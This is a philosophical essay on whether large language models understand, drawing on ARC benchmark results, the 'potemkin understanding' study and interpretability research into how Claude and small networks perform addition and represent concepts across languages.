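According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, our experience shows that writing essays, passing difficult exams and holding a conversation require understanding. Until recently, we had seen almost only people do these things. Now that machines do them too, either some machines understand, at least in the sense of having the ability, or the tasks don't require understanding.

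Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review studies of symbolic reasoning, deception and theory of mind (the capacity to work out what others believe or want). They report evidence from several studies that language models can solve tasks once thought to need humanlike cognition. They also describe the main rival explanation, which is that because the training is simple, a system trained to predict text has probably memorised patterns in the text, and its answers need no further explanation.

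One way to test this is to set problems that nobody has written about, as the AI researcher François Chollet tried to do in 2019 with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as blue squares falling until they land on a red one, and then apply it to a new grid. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reported that people find such puzzles intuitive and that language models typically find them harder.

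Chollet reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 per cent on unpublished puzzles from the original ARC-AGI test, and 87.5 per cent when it used about 172 times as much computing. The newer ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small interactive environments that people can solve, and leading models scored under one per cent when it came out. Early language models also did very badly on the original puzzles, so a low score at launch doesn't show a lasting limit.

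The o3 scores are good evidence that the model could find a rule it hadn't been told and use it. A sceptic can object that it had practised on the test's public training puzzles, but people also get better at puzzles by practising. The same model scored higher when it was given more computing, so the extra computing probably caused the gain. A system that only looked up memorised answers would have gained little from it.

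### Right definitions and wrong examples

A test score is evidence of an ability only if people know that those who get such a score usually have the ability. A person who can explain what a haiku is can nearly always recognise one, so a teacher who hears a good explanation doesn't need to test that person on a hundred poems. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same inference works for machines in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*.

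They describe a way of understanding a concept as a function *f* that sorts possible examples and definitions into valid (1) and invalid (0), and they call the correct function *f*\*. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question exposes her. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that catches every human misunderstanding:

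if a person's *f* agrees with *f*\* on the keystone, then *f* = *f*\*.

A machine might misunderstand a concept in ways no person does. It could then correctly answer every question in a keystone, a set that people answer entirely correctly only if they understand the concept, and still get other questions about the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

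Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it was asked to judge whether examples were genuine, to produce an example that met certain conditions, or to edit one so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The models failed at producing and at editing 40 per cent of the time each. They misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples, compared with the half they would have got wrong by guessing.

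In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no. To see how common such conflicts were, they asked models to produce examples and later to judge them. GPT-4o's judgements contradicted its own examples about 32 per cent of the time, compared with under 2 per cent for o3-mini.

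Hume says that when a familiar kind of cause or effect doesn't match our expectations, we should look for a difference in the causes. People expect anyone who can define a concept well to be able to use it. These models often failed to use concepts they had defined well, so their definitions probably had a different cause from a person's. The most likely cause is the training text, which is full of definitions.

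The study's main gap is that it didn't give the same tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, but they base this on inspecting examples of the failures. Some of the failures do seem odd, but others look like mistakes people make. In one, Claude was asked to write and answer its own question about cousins. It correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if the father of one and the mother of the other had grandfathers who were brothers, but then disagreed with its own answer. Many people who can say what a second cousin is would get confused by that question too.

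Students also recite definitions they can't use, which weakens the idea that stating a definition shows understanding, even in people. The researchers therefore simulated a stricter test, in which a model also had to classify some examples correctly before they credited it with the concept. Models that passed this test did only modestly better on later tasks.

All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study can't show how often current ones fail in the same way. It does show that a correct definition from a language model is weak evidence that the model can use the concept. Correct use in many new cases is much better evidence, and even these models applied concepts correctly more often than not.

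### Signs without their usual cause

The definitions are one example of a more general problem. An archaeologist who digs up a sensible letter can infer that somebody understood what it says. If she finds the same words on a sheet in a photocopier, she can still infer that somebody understood them, but not that the photocopier did. A language model trains on text written mostly by people who understood what they were writing, so the signs of understanding in its output may come from their understanding rather than from any of its own.

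Behaviour is weaker evidence of a mental state when a system has been trained to produce that behaviour. When Hume's dog cowers at an angry voice, fear is the obvious explanation, because nobody trained him on millions of descriptions of frightened dogs. But engineers adjust a language model until it produces the kinds of sentences that people take as signs of understanding, whatever goes on inside it.

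The objection is weakest when understanding is treated as an ability. Someone who imitates swimmers well enough to cross a lake can swim. Similarly, a program that gives good answers to a wide range of new letters, which a photocopier can't do, has at least part of the ability, however it acquired it. But the letters may be more similar to ones the program was trained on than they appear.

The objection is very strong for conscious grasp. People often write "now I see" and "I'm completely lost", so a system can learn where such remarks belong without having the experiences they describe. Because its reports would look the same either way, they aren't evidence that it has experiences. But that isn't evidence that it has none, since learning to imitate people who understand might itself lead a system to understand, just as an actor who prepares for years to play a surgeon could end up knowing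 some surgery.

### Inside a network that adds

Since the output of a language model is such doubtful evidence, many researchers examine what happens between the input and the output. Beckmann and Queloz argue that their findings make it increasingly hard to believe that language models use only superficial statistics about words. They take understanding to be the grasp of connections, and they distinguish three kinds:

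- Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing, such as a bridge's name and a picture of it.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects things in facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through a single rule.

Their example of the conceptual kind comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. Researchers there found a pattern of internal activity, called a feature, that appeared when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in various languages or showed a picture of it. The feature reached full strength only for that bridge. When they forced it to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the feature helps to produce talk of the bridge and doesn't just accompany it.

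Whether the feature is *about* the bridge is a further question. Beckmann and Queloz report an argument that training selects internal states for their effects and so gives them functions, much as natural selection gave hearts the function of pumping blood. If a state has the function of representing the bridge, activating it for something else is an error, and a state that can be in error seems to be about something. People who accept this theory of aboutness can use the experiment as evidence, but the experiment can't show whether the theory is right, and those who reject it will see only a useful correlation.

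The best evidence for principled understanding comes from a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add. The numbers wrap round at 113, as hours do at 12, so 55 + 71 is 126 − 113, or 13. The network soon got every sum in its training set right but did badly on all others, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

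The researchers then worked out its method. The network treats each number as an angle and adds by turning through one angle and then the other. It gives every possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* a score, which is roughly

score(*c*) = the sum of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) ÷ 113) over several values of *k*.

The cosine is 1, its highest value, when *c* is the right answer. The number *k* says how many times the angle goes round the circle in 113 steps. The network used five values of *k*, but two are enough to show why it needs more than one. These are the scores of four possible answers to 55 + 71:

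| Answer *c* | Score for *k* = 1 | Score for *k* = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 19 | 0.945 | 0.925 | 1.870 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

14 scores almost as well as 13 when only *k* = 1 is used, and so does 30 when only *k* = 20 is used. Only 13 gets the full score for both values of *k*.

The researchers disabled the parts of the network that carry out this method, and in a separate test they disabled everything else. They repeated both tests at different stages of training and found that the method had formed while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums rose sharply later, as a penalty on large connection strengths removed the memorised answers.

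So this network doesn't work like Block's list of conversations. Beckmann and Queloz say that the network's method meets the main conditions philosophers have set for understanding why something is so, because it brings many facts under one principle and extends to new cases. But the brass adding machine also uses one compact method to add any pair of numbers that fits on its tape, and its seven rules don't seem to give it any understanding of addition beyond the ability to get sums right. Unlike the brass machine, the network found its method from examples. But if a learning program had discovered the seven rules, a brass machine that followed them would be no different.

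### Claude carries the one

A system that understands addition should be able to use it outside a list of sums and to explain it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for both abilities in Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model. They built a partial copy of the model from features that are easier to interpret, traced how these features affected one another, and tested the results by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

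When the input was 36 + 59, researchers found two sets of features working side by side. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95.

The feature for "6 and 9" was also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where a period that began at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 and 9", the model predicted 1998 instead. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised strings of text.

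In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other models represent numbers along a helix. They propose that these models add by manipulating the helix, in a way that resembles the small network's use of angles. Language models may have no single way of adding.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got 95. Its answer was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The features they traced showed no sign of this method, only the same two pathways as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by simulating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition in a different way.

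In this case researchers could compare a language model's explanation of how it added with what it had actually done. The model said that it carried the one, but it hadn't. A child who says this normally has. The explanation is still a correct account of how to add, and a pupil could learn from it, so it is some evidence of understanding in the sense of an ability. People also misdescribe their own skills. Most cyclists will say that they turn left by steering left, although they first steer slightly to the right. But reports of what is going on inside are the chief evidence for conscious grasp, and this case shows that a language model's reports can be fluent and plausible but wrong.

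Another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues bears on Searle's contrast between the English and Chinese subsystems in his head. They asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features that seemed not to belong to any one language, 20 were active in all three cases. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat taken from an English sentence, the model gave an opposite of "hot" in whichever language it was using. So this model doesn't process Chinese and English separately. The experiment doesn't show whether the model's states are about small things at all, but if they are when it produces English, they probably are when it produces Chinese too.

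### How far the inside view reaches

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They offer their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a fair sample.

The mechanisms they missed might be cruder. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" because many mechanisms of very uneven quality work on the same task at once. Some researchers found a mechanism that correctly checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but mechanisms that respond to the subject matter often outweigh it. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits. People have the same weakness, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike the models, can override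 such shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain a lot.

An experiment by Merullo and colleagues directly tests whether everything a model does is recitation. They separated the parts of the model that matter for many inputs from those that matter for only a few. When they removed the specialised parts, the model got worse at reciting passages and at answering factual questions from memory, but kept most of its capacity for logical reasoning. If the reasoning had been recitation too, it should have declined just as much.

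These findings are strong evidence against the view that language models work only by memorised fragments. They are evidence of understanding to the extent that understanding consists in having such mechanisms. Someone who walked through Leibniz's mill with a correct label on every part would know what the machine did and how, but she would still need to know whether doing that amounts to understanding. She could reasonably say it does if understanding means the ability to use words, but she couldn't tell from the labels whether the machine had conscious grasp, because nobody has yet found out which mechanisms go with it, even in people.

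### The same signals in different material

Changing a brain usually changes both its material and its pattern of activity. To tell which one matters for understanding, an experimenter would have to change the material and keep the pattern. Engineers already do this with computers when they run the same language model on chips from different manufacturers and get nearly the same answers. But both chips are made of silicon, and people don't agree on whether either machine understands anything.

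A better experiment would start with a person, because she is a case in which understanding is not in doubt. Suppose that a patient needs an operation on a region of her brain that she uses to understand speech. Surgeons connect chips that take in the same signals as the region, change state in the same pattern and send out the same signals, and they add a switch so that either the neurons or the chips can do the work. They can also scramble the pattern in either material. The two main views then predict the following:

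| Material | Pattern | Does she understand, if only the pattern matters? | Does she understand, if neurons are needed too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Original | Yes | Yes |
| Neurons | Scrambled | No | No |
| Chips | Original | Yes | No |
| Chips | Scrambled | No | No |

Only the experiment in the third row could separate the views. Wada's test belongs in the second row, so it could not. Nobody can do the third experiment yet, because nobody knows the pattern well enough to copy it. Cochlear implants are only a small step towards it, because they replace damaged cells in the inner ear, and few people ever thought that those cells did the understanding. A microphone and electrodes do the work of the cells, and many people who had gone deaf can follow speech again.

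If the patient could still follow instructions, explain words and see the point of a new joke with the chips switched on, that would show that this part of her ability doesn't need neurons in that region. Searle could accept this, because he allows that other materials might have the right powers. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he complains that the idea of running the same program leaves out "the biologically specific powers of the brain". The surgeons could address this objection by trying several unrelated materials. If her ability survived every change of material and failed whenever they scrambled the pattern, Hume's rules of agreement and difference would both favor the pattern as the cause.

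If she lost the ability, the result would be harder to interpret, because the chips might be a poor copy, or the surgeons might have left out some way the region affects its neighbours, perhaps by releasing chemicals. The surgeons could correct such faults one at a time. If she still failed after they had copied everything a computer can copy, that would be real evidence for Penrose's view that brains do something no computation can.

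The experiment would tell us less about aboutness. Because the chips would receive signals from the same ears in the same world, externalists would expect her thoughts about Paris to remain about Paris. Searle might disagree, and nothing she said or did would show who was right.

Conscious grasp poses a worse problem, because the chips send the same signals as the neurons did to the rest of her brain, including the parts that move her mouth. She would therefore say that she followed every word, whether or not she experienced following it. Switching between chips and neurons wouldn't help, because her memory of the difference would depend on the same signals. The "No" in the third row could be true without anyone being able to observe it, as with Otto and his artificial neurons. Like Chalmers, many people would find it implausible that a woman with a few chips in her head could be so wrong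 about her own experience. If the surgeons went on until no neurons were left, her reports would come entirely from a machine, and people who distrust such reports from machines would have to decide when they had stopped believing her.
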